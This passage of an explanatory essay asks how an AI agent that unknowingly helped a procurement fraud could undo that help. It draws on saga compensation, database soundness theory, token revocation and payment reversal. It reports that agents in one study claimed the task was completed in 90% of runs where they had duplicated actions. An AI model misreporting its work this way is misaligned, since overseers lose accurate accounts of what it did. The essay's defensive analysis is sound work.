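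The flight-booking problem comes closest to withdrawal, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. RAC did best, but it ran 15 compensations when two would have been enough, which suggests that its agent kept booking and cancelling the same seats. When Perera and colleagues repeated the problem with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs. They attribute such drops to hallucination. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but none reliably cancelled the two simulated bookings.

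SagaLLM's scores also need some caution because the published code failed when Perera and colleagues ran it, and they repaired it themselves after its authors didn't reply. In an extra run of the permanent-breakdown problem with no limits, the repaired version made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. These only waste computing time in a simulation, but a real supplier would receive every cancellation.

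### Tools with no known compensation

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command. If RAC raised an error whenever it couldn't find an "unprint" command, it would interrupt a lot of harmless work. They add that no compensation system can help with an action whose side effects can't be reversed.

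This may be acceptable for recovering from a crash, but it is dangerous for withdrawing help. RAC would find no way to unsend the email containing the rival bids, so it would treat the email like a harmless database lookup. It could then finish its rollback without an error while the shell company still had the bids. Nobody reading the result would know that some of the help still had an effect, or that there was a reason to warn the company.

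It would be safer to treat a tool as harmless only if its description marks it as read-only. MCP has a label for this, and Li (2026) gave simulated tools similar labels in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. Any other action without a compensating transaction would go on a list of help still in place, for a person to deal with.

RAC also rolls back everything in its log. If the purchasing agent had paid three honest suppliers during the same run, RAC would try to reverse those payments too. Perera and colleagues leave partial rollback to future research.

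### Actions that happened twice

Undoing actions from a log also requires the log to show correctly how many times each action happened. Li's September 2026 study tested what agents do when they can't tell whether an action has taken effect. It covered 25,930 runs with nine models on six simulated services, and a hidden ledger recorded every real effect.

When a service completed a request but its reply was lost, the six frontier models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually checked before trying again. They duplicated the action in only 0.5% of these runs. When the original request was still on its way, they produced duplicates in 56% of runs, because an agent would check, find nothing, and send the request again before the first one arrived. When the network delivered a request twice, 74% of runs produced duplicates, and the agent saw only an ordinary success message.

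Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of a delayed request unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. Until the request arrives, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost. An agent that always resends lost requests will therefore sometimes resend delayed ones. An idempotency key solves this if both copies of the request carry the same key. When Li let every tool accept keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off their first attempt or changed it when they retried.

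An agent can duplicate a refund as easily as a payment. Duplicates among the original actions are harder to notice. If the network delivered the $8,000 card payment twice, the agent's log would show one payment, and a saga would recover at most $8,000 of the $16,000. The agent would probably not mention the problem, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. An agent should compare its log with the bank's records before it starts an undo.

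The comparison would also catch payments that the log lists as failed. RAC's rollback covers completed actions, so it could miss a payment that timed out but went through anyway. RAC's automatic retries are another risk. In Li's tests, software that silently retried failed requests reduced the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. (Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice.)

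Few agent systems offer any kind of undo. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information became faulty, or what resources it took. The 27 include systems that only correct an agent's own memory, and Ding and colleagues think that reversing outside effects such as payments is rarer still. Their collection is not exhaustive, but they searched specifically for work on rollback.

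### When nothing has failed

All of these systems respond to problems with the task. Cloudflare's service begins an undo only when the whole workflow is about to fail. RAC responds to tool errors and to problems a developer has told it to look for, and SagaLLM responds to failed checks. The only thing wrong with the purchasing agent's task was its purpose. All seven steps succeeded and did what the manager wanted.

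By the time the agent learns who owns the supplier, its saga is also over. Under the 1987 rules, a saga with a beginning and an end in the log needs no further action. Cloudflare keeps its link to the compensation code only while the workflow is running. The undo instructions may therefore be gone before anyone has a reason to use them.

The undo should start when something the agent relied on is found to be false, in this case the belief that the supplier is an independent business. The agent then has to find every action based on that belief. This requires each action to carry a link to the records that justified it, a property Ding and colleagues call "rollback traceability". With these links, the agent could identify the steps that helped the shell company and leave the payments to honest suppliers alone.

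The abort-saga command from 1987 is a useful starting point for withdrawing an agent's earlier help, because a program can issue it even when nothing has failed. A version for withdrawal would have to work after the saga had ended, so the system would need to keep the log and the compensating transactions, including one for the last step. The command should also record what the agent discovered, so that someone can check it before taking money back from a supplier who may be innocent.

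It would also have to close the task. RAC responds to an error by retrying and then looking for another way to do the same thing. If a developer reported the fraud to RAC as an ordinary error, it might look for another way to pay the shell company. SagaLLM would cancel the affected steps and then replan them.

### The purchasing task as a saga

Written as a saga and undone from the last step to the first, the purchasing task looks like this:

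| Step | Compensation | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| T7: deploy the approval script | C7: remove the script | Yes, for future invoices |
| T6: email the rival bids | C6: ask the recipient to delete them | No, a request doesn't take the information back |
| T5: pay $8,000 by card and $40,000 by transfer | C5: seek a refund and recall the transfer | Partly, because others may have to agree |
| T4: sell 1,000 fund units | C4: buy 1,000 units | Yes, at the current price |
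| T3: issue the access token | C3: revoke the token | Yes |
| T2: add the vendor to the database | C2: deactivate the entry | Yes |
| T1: edit the supplier's file | C1: put back the old account number | Yes, if somebody saved it |

A standard saga would have no C7, because T7 is the last step, so the script would keep approving invoices. RAC would probably skip C6. If the bank refused to recall the transfer, both RAC and Cloudflare's service would stop at C5, and the token would work until it expired.

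The agent doesn't have to undo the steps in strict reverse order. That order protects steps that depend on earlier ones, and Garcia-Molina and Salem relaxed it for steps that had run in parallel. Nothing else in the undo depends on the token, so the agent can start by revoking it and removing the script. The vendor entry should probably stay, with payments blocked, until the accounts department has recorded any refunds against it.

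## Effects that remain because others acted on the help

One command can deactivate the shell company's entry in the vendor database, but it doesn't reverse decisions people made during the three hours the entry was live. A buyer may have placed an order with the shell company, or the buyer's company may have turned away a competing supplier because it already had enough suppliers.

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz addressed this problem in 1990. They explicitly included transactions that a system has no reason to refuse when it commits them, but that later turn out to be mistakes because of outside facts. Adding the vendor was one such transaction.

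Roughly, a transaction is dependent if it reads what the mistaken transaction wrote before anything overwrites it. One remedy, called cascading aborts, is to undo all the dependent transactions too, then everything that depended on those, and so on. This can spread without limit, so Korth and colleagues leave the dependents' work in place. In their example, a customer returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have led the shop to reorder stock and put the customer on a mailing list. Whether a refund should also cancel the order and remove the name is a matter of shop policy, which whoever writes the compensation has to decide.

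### A test for a complete undo

Korth and colleagues also defined what a complete undo would achieve. Let S be the state of the database at the start. Let X be the history of what then happened, consisting of the original action, the dependent actions and the compensation. Let Y be a run of the dependent actions alone, starting from the same S. The history X is sound if

X(S) = Y(S)

where X(S) is the state that X produces from S. The database must end up as it would have been if the dependents had acted and the mistaken action had never happened. This differs from going back to S, because the dependents' own work should still be there.

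Since Y never took place, working it out requires the dependents' programs as well as the log. With different data, a program might have done something else or been unable to run. For example, nobody can order from the shell company unless it is in the vendor database, so if the dependents include such an order, there is no valid Y to compare with. Korth and colleagues count these histories as unsound.

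Their first theorem is that an undo is sound if every operation in the compensation commutes with every operation of the dependents. Two operations commute if they have the same result in either order. The compensation can therefore be moved back past each dependent operation, without changing the final state, until it comes straight after the original action. There the two cancel out, and only the dependents remain. Gray's method of correcting the stock by subtraction meets this condition.

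The argument depends on the compensation exactly reversing the action when nothing happens in between. *Compensation methods to support cooperative applications* (Spelt and Even, 2001) says designers usually took this for granted, and shows how to check it with Isabelle, a program for constructing mathematical proofs. One of its examples removes an item from a document. The removal fails if the item was never there, so the compensation must put the item back only if the removal succeeded. The purchasing agent needs the same precaution, because if it tried to add a supplier already in the database, deleting the entry would destroy somebody else's record.

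### Three empty seats

The theorem does not apply when a dependent bases a decision on data that the compensation will change. Korth and colleagues give the example of a flight with 100 seats.

| Event | Seats reserved | Requests rejected so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 10 |
| A customer books 5 seats | 100 | 10 |
| Another customer asks for 3 seats and gets none | 100 | 11 |
| The airline cancels the booking of 5 | 95 | 11 |
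| Outcome if the booking of 5 had never happened | 98 | 10 |

The last two rows differ, so the history is unsound, even though the cancellation worked as intended. It restored the number of reservations, which no dependent had changed, and left alone the number of rejections, which only the dependent had changed. But the request for three seats failed because of a booking that no longer exists, and the cancellation doesn't reverse that failure.

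Korth and colleagues consider this result intuitively acceptable. It may be acceptable for the airline's records, but it might not be for the three people who had to find another flight. The paper also mentions a better kind of cancellation, which moves people from a waiting list into the free seats. If the airline had put the party of three on a waiting list, the flight would have ended up with 98 reservations after all.

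The second step of the purchasing task can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the company allows ten approved furniture suppliers and has nine. The agent adds the shell company as the tenth. An hour later an honest rival applies, and the registration program rejects it because the list is full. When the agent deactivates the false entry, the company is back to nine suppliers, but the rival's application is still rejected. Without the agent's help, the rival would have become the tenth supplier.

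A better compensation would find and reopen applications that the company rejected while the false entry was live. This is possible only if somebody recorded the reason for each rejection, and it helps only if the rival still wants the business.

### Soundness and complicity

Korth and colleagues' soundness test is only analogous to the Model Penal Code's rule that a helper must make his help wholly ineffective, and neither source makes the comparison. The analogy is useful because the two tests can give opposite results.

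An undo is unsound if it leaves any lasting difference in the database, whether or not that difference helps the wrongdoer. The rival's rejection is enough to make the undo of step 2 unsound. But if the shell company lost its place on the list before it could use that place, that part of the agent's help may well have become wholly ineffective. The rival still has a grievance, but that doesn't make the agent's help more useful to the manager.

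Soundness is less strict in other ways. It covers only the database, and Korth and colleagues leave out what Gray called real actions. The vendor database could therefore pass the test while the shell company still had its rivals' bids. Soundness also doesn't depend on when the undo happens, whereas a helper has to withdraw before the offense.

### Weaker guarantees

Exact soundness is often out of reach, so Korth and colleagues define approximate versions, in which the designer chooses a looser relation than equality between the two final states. A typical choice is to require that an important condition hold after the undo if it would have held without the original action. For the airline, the condition might be that reservations never exceed seats. The history that failed the exact test passes this one, because 95 and 98 are both below 100.

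To withdraw help, a designer could require that the shell company be unable to receive any more orders or payments. This condition is closer to the legal standard than exact soundness is, because it concerns what the wrongdoer can still do. But a careless designer could pick a condition that is easy to satisfy and leaves the manager with most of what he wanted.

Even these weaker guarantees hold only under strict conditions. One theorem requires, among other things, that the dependents' programs have no branches and don't store what they read for later use. A program that gives one employee a raise could qualify. Another also allows a program that calculates everybody's raise from the lowest salary, but it still rules out branches. A third permits branches if the original action ran in isolation and it would have been acceptable for the compensation to run before the dependents. Korth and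 colleagues call the requirements "quite severe" and accept that many practical transactions don't meet them. None of the theorems covers a buyer who reads the vendor list and decides for herself.

### When the dependent is the wrongdoer

Korth and colleagues protect dependents because they assume the dependents' work is worth keeping. In the purchasing case, the manager could easily be the first person to use the vendor entry, for example by signing a one-year supply contract with the shell company while the entry is live. The contract is a dependent action, so an undo that left it intact would preserve the benefit he was after.

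A stricter rule for protecting dependents could make this worse. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a system that checks each action a language model proposes before committing it, and rejects any compensation that would leave an active dependent without something it relies on. This is sensible when a company wants to reverse a reservation but has already shipped goods that depend on it. In a fraud, though, the manager could protect the vendor entry by signing the contract quickly, because somebody would then have to end the contract before the agent could remove the entry.

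An undo meant to withdraw help should therefore cascade through the manager's own dependent transactions but spare those of innocent people where it can. In *Rewriting histories*, Liu, Ammann and Jajodia (2000) developed an algorithm for removing malicious transactions that a database has already committed, without discarding all the good ones. They point out that this is difficult because malicious transactions can affect good ones, directly or through other transactions. For example, an honest buyer's order for desks from the shell company has to be cancelled, and the undo won't find her the new supplier she needs.

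### Running the dependents again

Korth and colleagues compare the real outcome with a hypothetical run of the dependents alone. If the dependents are computer requests, a system can sometimes carry out that run. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a mail server that does this to help administrators recover from mistakes such as a badly configured spam filter.

During normal use, the software logs what each user asks for, such as deleting a particular message. To undo a mistake, the administrator restores the whole server to an earlier snapshot (rewind) and corrects the fault (repair). The software then reruns the logged requests on the corrected server (replay).

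By then, users have seen the results of the first run. The software compares what each user saw with what the replay produces. If a message has changed or disappeared, the software puts a note in the user's mailbox explaining why. If the replay changes the text of a message that a user read and then deleted, the reason for deleting it may no longer apply, so the software can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again.

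Mail that the server wrongly rejected is harder to put right. Once the sender has received a final rejection, Brown and Patterson don't deliver the message on replay, because the sender may already have done something else about it. They delay the final rejection, typically by four hours, and meanwhile tell the sender that the server will keep trying. A similar delay would have saved the furniture supplier's application, because the agent discovered the fraud after three hours and the company could have withdrawn the rejection before it became final.

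In tests with 10,000 simulated users, the undo software added 62 milliseconds to an empty mail-delivery session and 484 milliseconds to the median mail-reading session. At full load, replay ran only about 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so replaying three busy hours would take more than two hours. Brown and Patterson tested the software's performance and left how well administrators would use it to a later study.

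### Running only what changed

Replaying everything is wasteful if the mistake affected only a few later actions. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, a system for repairing a Linux computer after a break-in. Retro records which programs read and wrote which files. Once an administrator identifies the attacker's action, Retro removes its effects and reruns only the later actions whose inputs have changed.

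In the Retro paper's main example, an attacker, Eve, adds an account for herself to the computer's password file. Later a legitimate user, Alice, logs in, and the login program reads the same file. Alice's login therefore depends on Eve's change, but it uses only her own line. Retro repeats the lookup, gets the same answer and leaves the rest of the login alone. In a test where an attacker had changed a password, this kind of check reduced the number of processes Retro had to repair from 430 to 1.

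Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attack scenarios. It repaired six without help, and in two it needed a person to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker. In the other two, people had to redo some work by hand because Retro couldn't rerun their side of a network connection. Retro also can't change what users have already seen, so it emails them a comparison of the old and corrected output. Recording everything slowed a website for submitting conference papers by 35% and used about 4 GB of storage a day. The heaviest workloads ran up to 127% slower and needed as much as 150 GB.

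In one scenario, a student broke into a professor's grade file and changed it, and an accomplice then copied it. Retro restored the file and its permissions and reran the accomplice's copy command, which now failed because it had depended on a permission that the student had changed. Nobody had to identify the accomplice as guilty. If he had read the grades or sent the copy to another computer, however, Retro could not have undone that.

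Kim and colleagues also found a case where it was better not to reproduce the hypothetical history exactly. An administrator had created Alice's account after Eve's, and the computer had assigned Alice the next free user number. Rerunning the command without Eve's account would have given Alice a different number, and Retro would have had to repeat her whole session. They changed the procedure so that Alice kept her old number if it was still available, which is strictly speaking unsound but better for Alice.

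Retro works on one computer. *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) extends automatic repair to separate services that exchange data. Its system, Aire, recovered from four realistic attacks, but each service's software has to be adapted to work with it. The company might persuade an honest supplier to do this, but the shell company has no reason to help undo a fraud that benefits it.

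### Dependents that the log misses

Newer systems trace dependencies inside an agent's own work. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software for cases where users change an instruction while an agent is working. The software stops the affected work, redoes it and keeps the rest. It left no outdated results in 300 runs designed to be difficult. In two ordinary agent applications, it made 41% to 56% fewer calls to the language model than starting again. If the dependency records are incomplete, it redoes more of the work, up to the whole task. That is safe for calculations, which only take time and money to repeat, but an agent can't likewise cancel every contract that might be connected with the shell company.

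Notes in the agent's memory can also depend on earlier notes. A note that the supplier is approved may have led to a second note recommending it for future orders, and deleting the first leaves the second in place. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces the consequences of a false memory and removes those without independent support. In 150 test cases, the method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, which used a language model to judge what to repair. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the original failure recurred in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. For an agent withdrawing from a fraud, the recurrence rate may matter more, because an agent that again comes to believe the supplier is approved could pay it again.

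Checking for independent support could also help in deciding which human decisions to keep. If the company raised its furniture budget because of both the new supplier and a separate review, the review may still justify the increase. The method's test is lenient, however, because one independent source is enough to preserve a plan, even if that source supports only part of the plan.

All these methods depend on good records. *TRW* (2026) points out that including an unnecessary dependent makes the repair less efficient, while missing one may leave it unrepaired and rules out any guarantee of restoration. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) accordingly measures the completeness of a rollback only over known dependents. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) suggests combining the dependencies in an agent's plan with the observed reads and writes, and checking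 more widely when the effects are uncertain.

The purchasing agent therefore has to look beyond its own list of seven steps. If the vendor database logs who opened the shell company's entry, the agent can give those names to the accounts department, which can ask each person what they did next. The log won't include a buyer who heard about the supplier from a colleague.

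## Revoking credentials and access

The access token from step 3 is simpler to deal with than the vendor entry. The company's systems just have to stop accepting it, and nobody has to work out what would have happened without it. But revocation only affects what happens afterwards, and it can take anywhere from seconds to the rest of the token's lifetime to take effect.

### Who can cancel a token

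Many online services manage tokens under OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. An authorization server issues the tokens, a program called the client holds them, and a service, such as the company's supplier portal, accepts them. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out the standard way to cancel one:

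1. The client sends the token to a dedicated address on the authorization server, along with its own credentials.
2. The server checks the credentials and whether it issued the token to this client. If it didn't, it refuses the request.
3. The server invalidates the token and, depending on its policy, related tokens too.
4. The server replies with a success code.

The check in step 2 could stop the purchasing agent. If the agent obtained the token in its own name and passed it on, it can cancel it. If it registered the shell company as the client, only the shell company can use this procedure, and it has no reason to. The standard also lets the owner of the data or the authorization server withdraw access at any time, but for that the agent needs administrator rights or the help of someone who has them. (Whether it should suspend access on mere suspicion is a separate matter.)

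The server returns a success code even if the token it received was never valid, since there is nothing to cancel. This makes the request idempotent, so the agent can safely repeat it after a dropped connection. But an agent that sends the wrong string also gets a success code while the real token keeps working, so somebody should check the real token's status afterwards.

The shell company may also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a client exchanges for new access tokens. Cancelling an access token may leave the refresh token valid, in which case the shell company could get a new access token within seconds and the 24-hour limit would do little to restrict its access. Cancelling the refresh token is safer, because a server that can revoke access tokens should then also cancel those issued under the same permission. Some servers can't revoke access tokens, so those tokens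 keep working until they expire.

### How long the token keeps working

Some tokens are only references to a record on the authorization server, so a service that receives one has to look it up there. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way to do this. The service sends the token to the server, which checks whether it has expired or been revoked and replies that it is active or inactive.

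Other tokens are self-contained. A JSON Web Token, the best-known format, can carry permissions and an expiry time, along with a digital signature that shows who issued it. The portal can check all of this without contacting the issuer, which saves time and network traffic. But cancelling the token at the issuer doesn't change the copy the shell company holds. The signature on that copy is still valid, so the portal accepts the token until it expires, unless the portal is notified of the cancellation some other way.

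Many systems fall in between, because a service can save the issuer's answer and reuse it. Richer warns that a revoked token may keep working until the saved answer expires. Services that handle sensitive data can stop saving answers, but this increases traffic.

The exposure after discovery is therefore

E = min(L, R + P)

where L is the token's remaining life, R is the time it takes to get the revocation recorded, and P is the time until every service that accepts the token applies the revocation. The purchasing agent discovers the fraud three hours after issuing a 24-hour token, so L is 21 hours. Suppose R is one minute.

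| How the portal checks the token | P | Exposure after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the signature and expiry time itself | No limit | 21 hours |
| Asks the issuer and reuses the answer for an hour | Up to 1 hour | Up to 1 hour and 1 minute |
| Asks the issuer every time | Close to zero | About 1 minute |

If the shell company has a refresh token that still works, L has to include the life of that token as well.

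The formula leaves out the three hours before the discovery. Even with the fastest check, the shell company has had access for just over three hours, so speeding up revocation further gains almost nothing. Short-lived tokens help more when services check them offline. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest issuing access tokens that expire quickly and letting clients renew them. If the tokens lasted 15 minutes, cancelling the refresh token would end access within about 15 minutes, even if the portal never contacted the issuer.

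The company could also replace the key it signs its tokens with. Once the portal stopped accepting the old key, it would reject the shell company's token along with every honest supplier's.

### When the revocation has to travel

The shell company may also have used its access to open a session with another provider, such as a delivery service that accepts the company's logins. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages that providers can send each other in such cases. A provider can use one message to report that a session has been revoked, optionally with the time and reason, and another to report that somebody has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential. The profile applies to "human or robotic users", which could include AI agents.

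The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced in September 2025 that the profile and the framework that carries its messages were finished standards. A companion document on making different products work together is still a draft. Members were due to vote on it in autumn 2026, but that September the working group decided to revise it and restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

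Delivering such a message doesn't guarantee that anyone's access ends. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with eight gateways, programs that stand between agents and their tools and check each call against stored permissions. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still stored the revocation and reported success. Of 225 later calls, 112 went through its gateways, and all 112 created real files or database rows. The result was the same in all 30 rounds on each of two sets of machines. Once the link was back, the gateways rejected every call.

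About half the calls got through because half the gateways were cut off, so that share isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail in practice. In a smaller test, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini chose its own calls. When the revocation reached the gateways, all 31 of the agent's further attempts failed. When it didn't reach them, 344 calls went through and 145 of them changed something.

Liu and colleagues also prove that delivery records alone can't show whether a revocation has worked, because they look identical whether every gateway has applied it or one has missed it. Somebody therefore has to collect a confirmation from each gateway and check separately that no further effects occurred. Even then, the result covers only the listed gateways and the period of the check. In the exposure formula, P runs until the last gateway rejects the token, which may be long after the sender's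 screen shows "delivered".

### Permissions the shell company passed on

Suppose the shell company has shared its access with its accounting firm's program and a freight company, and an honest supplier has also authorized the freight company. Revoking the shell company's access should also revoke the accounting program's, but the freight company should keep the access the supplier gave it.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for this. Treat the permissions as a network G, in which each link is one party's grant to another. Let reach(G) be everyone whose permission traces back to a trusted source. If somebody withdraws link e, those who should lose access are

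T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

A party loses access only if every route to it used the withdrawn link. (The rule assumes that one valid route is enough, so it doesn't suit a company that requires two approvals.)

Simpler methods can revoke too much access or too little. Cancelling everything downstream of the shell company would cut off the freight company, while cancelling only what appears in the purchasing company's own records could miss the accounting firm, which belongs to another organization. In a test with 25 combinations of workflow and input, each run 20 times, the exact rule preserved access in all 320 cases where the downstream method would have cut off an agent that had another valid route.

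Now suppose the manager has also granted the shell company permission himself. Withdrawing only the agent's grant, or only the manager's, takes nobody's access away. Software that works out the two results separately and then combines them will therefore leave the shell company with access even though both grants are gone. Liu and colleagues show that the system has to calculate the effect of both withdrawals together.

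If the agent can withdraw only its own grant, it has arguably still made that part of its help ineffective, because the shell company now gets in only through the manager's grant. The Model Penal Code's first route concerns the helper's own contribution. The company whose systems are exposed would still want both grants revoked.

With capability-based security, the agent can revoke access without tracing the network. Holding a reference to a resource is itself the permission to use it. Because people can pass references on, the agent would give the shell company a reference to a revocable forwarder, a small program that relays requests to the portal and returns the replies. When the agent switches the forwarder off, it stops working for everyone who has a reference to it, including people the agent doesn't know about. The agent has to set this up before granting access, and the portal must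 not accept the shell company's requests by any other route.

### What revocation leaves behind

In the three hours the token worked, the shell company could have downloaded a price list, created a second user account, issued itself a new key, or queued an invoice for overnight payment. None of these necessarily still depends on the original token, so revoking it may not undo the damage.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe how a queued job can still run after its authorization is revoked. An agent places a job in another provider's queue. The agent's operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the program exit. All three steps succeed, but the provider has already accepted the job and may run it without checking the token again.

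Zhu and Wang tested possible remedies in a small simulation with no outside services. In both runs where they only cancelled the task, an action the agent had already scheduled went ahead. It also went ahead when they withdrew the agent's authority centrally but not at the service carrying out the action. In both runs where that service also blocked the old authority, the action failed. Such a block would stop the overnight invoice, but they say it doesn't reverse effects that committed before it.

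A single token can give broad access. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found 119 working tokens for the code-hosting service GitHub exposed on public websites. Together they gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private. Twenty tokens let the holder change automated build procedures, and 20 let the holder publish software packages. If an intruder had used a token to publish a malicious package, revoking the token would not have removed the package.

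Somebody therefore has to go through the log of what the shell company did with its token, close each new account, revoke each new key separately, and stop each queued job. A new key may have been used to create others, so they have to keep searching until they find no more. The shell company keeps the price list it downloaded, even after the token is revoked.

If a reliable log shows that nobody used the token, revoking it ensures that this part of the agent's help has no effect once every service has stopped accepting the token.

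### Keys that nobody revokes

The slowest part is often getting somebody to revoke the key. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) tracks passwords, keys and other secrets that people have accidentally published in code on GitHub. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. Among secrets from 2025, the share was 77%. GitGuardian sells tools for managing such leaks, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. But it plausibly explains that teams put off replacing a key because doing so can break any program that still uses it.

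University researchers found a similar reluctance. Demir and colleagues searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, which had been public for 12 months on average. They then emailed the people responsible and tracked what happened. (The count of working keys starts below the count of visible ones, probably because some services blocked the researchers' checks of whether keys still worked.)

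| | Before the emails | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys still visible on websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

Within two weeks, half the keys had disappeared from the websites, but only about a quarter had stopped working. Removing a key from the page isn't enough, because archives and earlier visitors may have copies. Some owners may not have realized this. The rise in visible keys by day 172 probably reflects accidental re-exposure, since the number of working keys kept falling. Nearly six months after the warnings, 56% of the keys still worked.

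An agent could make the same mistake by deleting the message in which it sent the token, because the shell company would still have the token.

These figures concern accidental leaks, mostly of keys that don't expire quickly, so they can't be used to predict what would happen to a 24-hour token. They show how large R can become when revocation depends on a person reading an email. They are also a reason to give each supplier its own token, because the company can then cancel the shell company's token without breaking anyone else's access, which removes the usual reason for delay.

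### Credentials designed for agents

Agents often use a person's login or a shared key. Revoking either can lock out the person or stop other programs. Sharing credentials also makes it hard to tell afterwards which actions were the agent's.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose identifying the user and the agent with separate tokens. A third, the delegation token, records what the user has authorized the agent to do. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two, so a service can check both identities and the authorization. With this design, the company could end the manager's delegation to the purchasing agent without closing the manager's account or stopping the agent's work for other people.

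The proposal says that a delegation token should state conditions such as an expiry time or an address for checking revocation. A token with only an expiry time would fit that description but still have the same 21-hour problem. Ending the agent's own authority also doesn't necessarily end the authority it has granted to others. To end the shell company's authority as well, the company's token would need a link back to the agent's. South and colleagues describe a design and some use cases, but they didn't measure how quickly a revocation would take effect.

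More recent proposals restrict credentials further. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) keeps an agent's keys in secure hardware and ties short-lived access tokens to them, so a copied token is of little use without the key. When the agent's identity provider revokes its access, a shared security signal causes the hardware to destroy the keys. *Provable Authority* (2026) rechecks an agent's authority each time a service is about to rely on it, then issues a credential that works only once. After that use there is nothing to revoke, as long as restoring a checkpoint doesn't erase the record of it, but the action the credential authorized remains in place.

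*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which an agent that grants a permission has to keep proving that it is still running. If the proofs stop, the permissions below it lapse after a limited time. Under this scheme, the purchasing agent could withdraw the token by halting, whereas halting has no effect on an ordinary token. But honest suppliers would also lose access if the agent crashed or finished its job normally, unless it had first handed the task of renewing their access to another system.

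## Reversing payments and executed trades

Revoking the shell company's token doesn't return the $48,000 that the purchasing agent paid it. Whether the agent's company can recover the money depends largely on how the agent sent it, because each type of payment becomes final at a different time.

Finality protects the payee. A furniture maker couldn't safely spend a customer's payment on timber if the customer could take it back at any moment. But money can arrive long before the payment is final. A shop usually receives the money from a card sale within a few days, though the cardholder's bank may still be able to take it back months later. An instant transfer arrives and becomes final within a few seconds.

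The table covers the main methods in American practice, roughly from the easiest to reverse to the hardest.

| Payment | Who can act | By when | Grounds | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card, authorized but not captured | The seller | Before capture | Any | The seller's |
| Card, refund | The seller | After capture | Any | The seller's |
| Card, chargeback | The cardholder, through the card's issuer | Often 120 days | Fraud, non-delivery, faulty goods, processing errors | The issuer's; the seller can contest it |
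| Bank debit or credit | The sender | 5 banking days after settlement | Mainly duplicates and wrong payees, amounts or dates | Nobody's, but the reversal can bounce |
| Wire, before a bank accepts it | The sender | Before acceptance | Any | Nobody's |
| Wire, after the payee's bank accepts it | The sender, by request | In practice, before the payee moves the money | No authorization, or one of three mistakes | The payee's bank's |
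| Instant transfer | The sender's bank, by request | In practice, before the payee moves the money | Any, for a request | The payee's bank's, and usually the payee's |
| Cryptocurrency | The recipient | Any time | Any | The recipient's |
| Stablecoin | The issuer | While the tokens are at a known address | Usually a legal order | The issuer's |

The last column matters most in a fraud, because the payee is the wrongdoer. A shell company that could refund a card payment in a minute has no reason to do so.

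### Card payments

When somebody pays by card, the bank that issued the card authorizes the charge and sets the money aside. The seller collects the money later, often at the end of the day, in a step called capture. Before capture, the seller can release the authorization. If the seller never captures the money, the authorization lapses, usually within days. The buyer normally can't release it alone, because the bank has already told the seller that the money is available.

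Three hours after the card payment, the $8,000 might not have moved yet, but the agent would still need the shell company's cooperation to stop the transfer. It would also need that cooperation to get a refund after capture.

A chargeback doesn't need the seller's consent. The cardholder disputes the payment, and the issuer takes the money back from the seller's bank through the card network. The seller's bank then takes it from the seller. The seller can fight this with evidence such as a delivery receipt, and if the two banks can't agree, the network decides. If the seller has emptied its account and disappeared, its bank generally bears the loss. Card payments to a fraudster are therefore unusually easy to recover, because the refund doesn't depend on finding the money.

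The cardholder needs a reason that the network recognizes. The company would struggle to claim that the payment was unauthorized, because its own agent made it on the orders of a manager entitled to give them. Non-delivery is a better ground if the shell company delivered nothing. If it delivered ten overpriced desks, the company has a weaker case, because its complaint is about who owns the supplier, and the desks may be perfectly good. American consumers also have a statutory right to dispute billing errors on credit cards, but a business mostly has to rely on the network's rules.

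### Bank debits and credits

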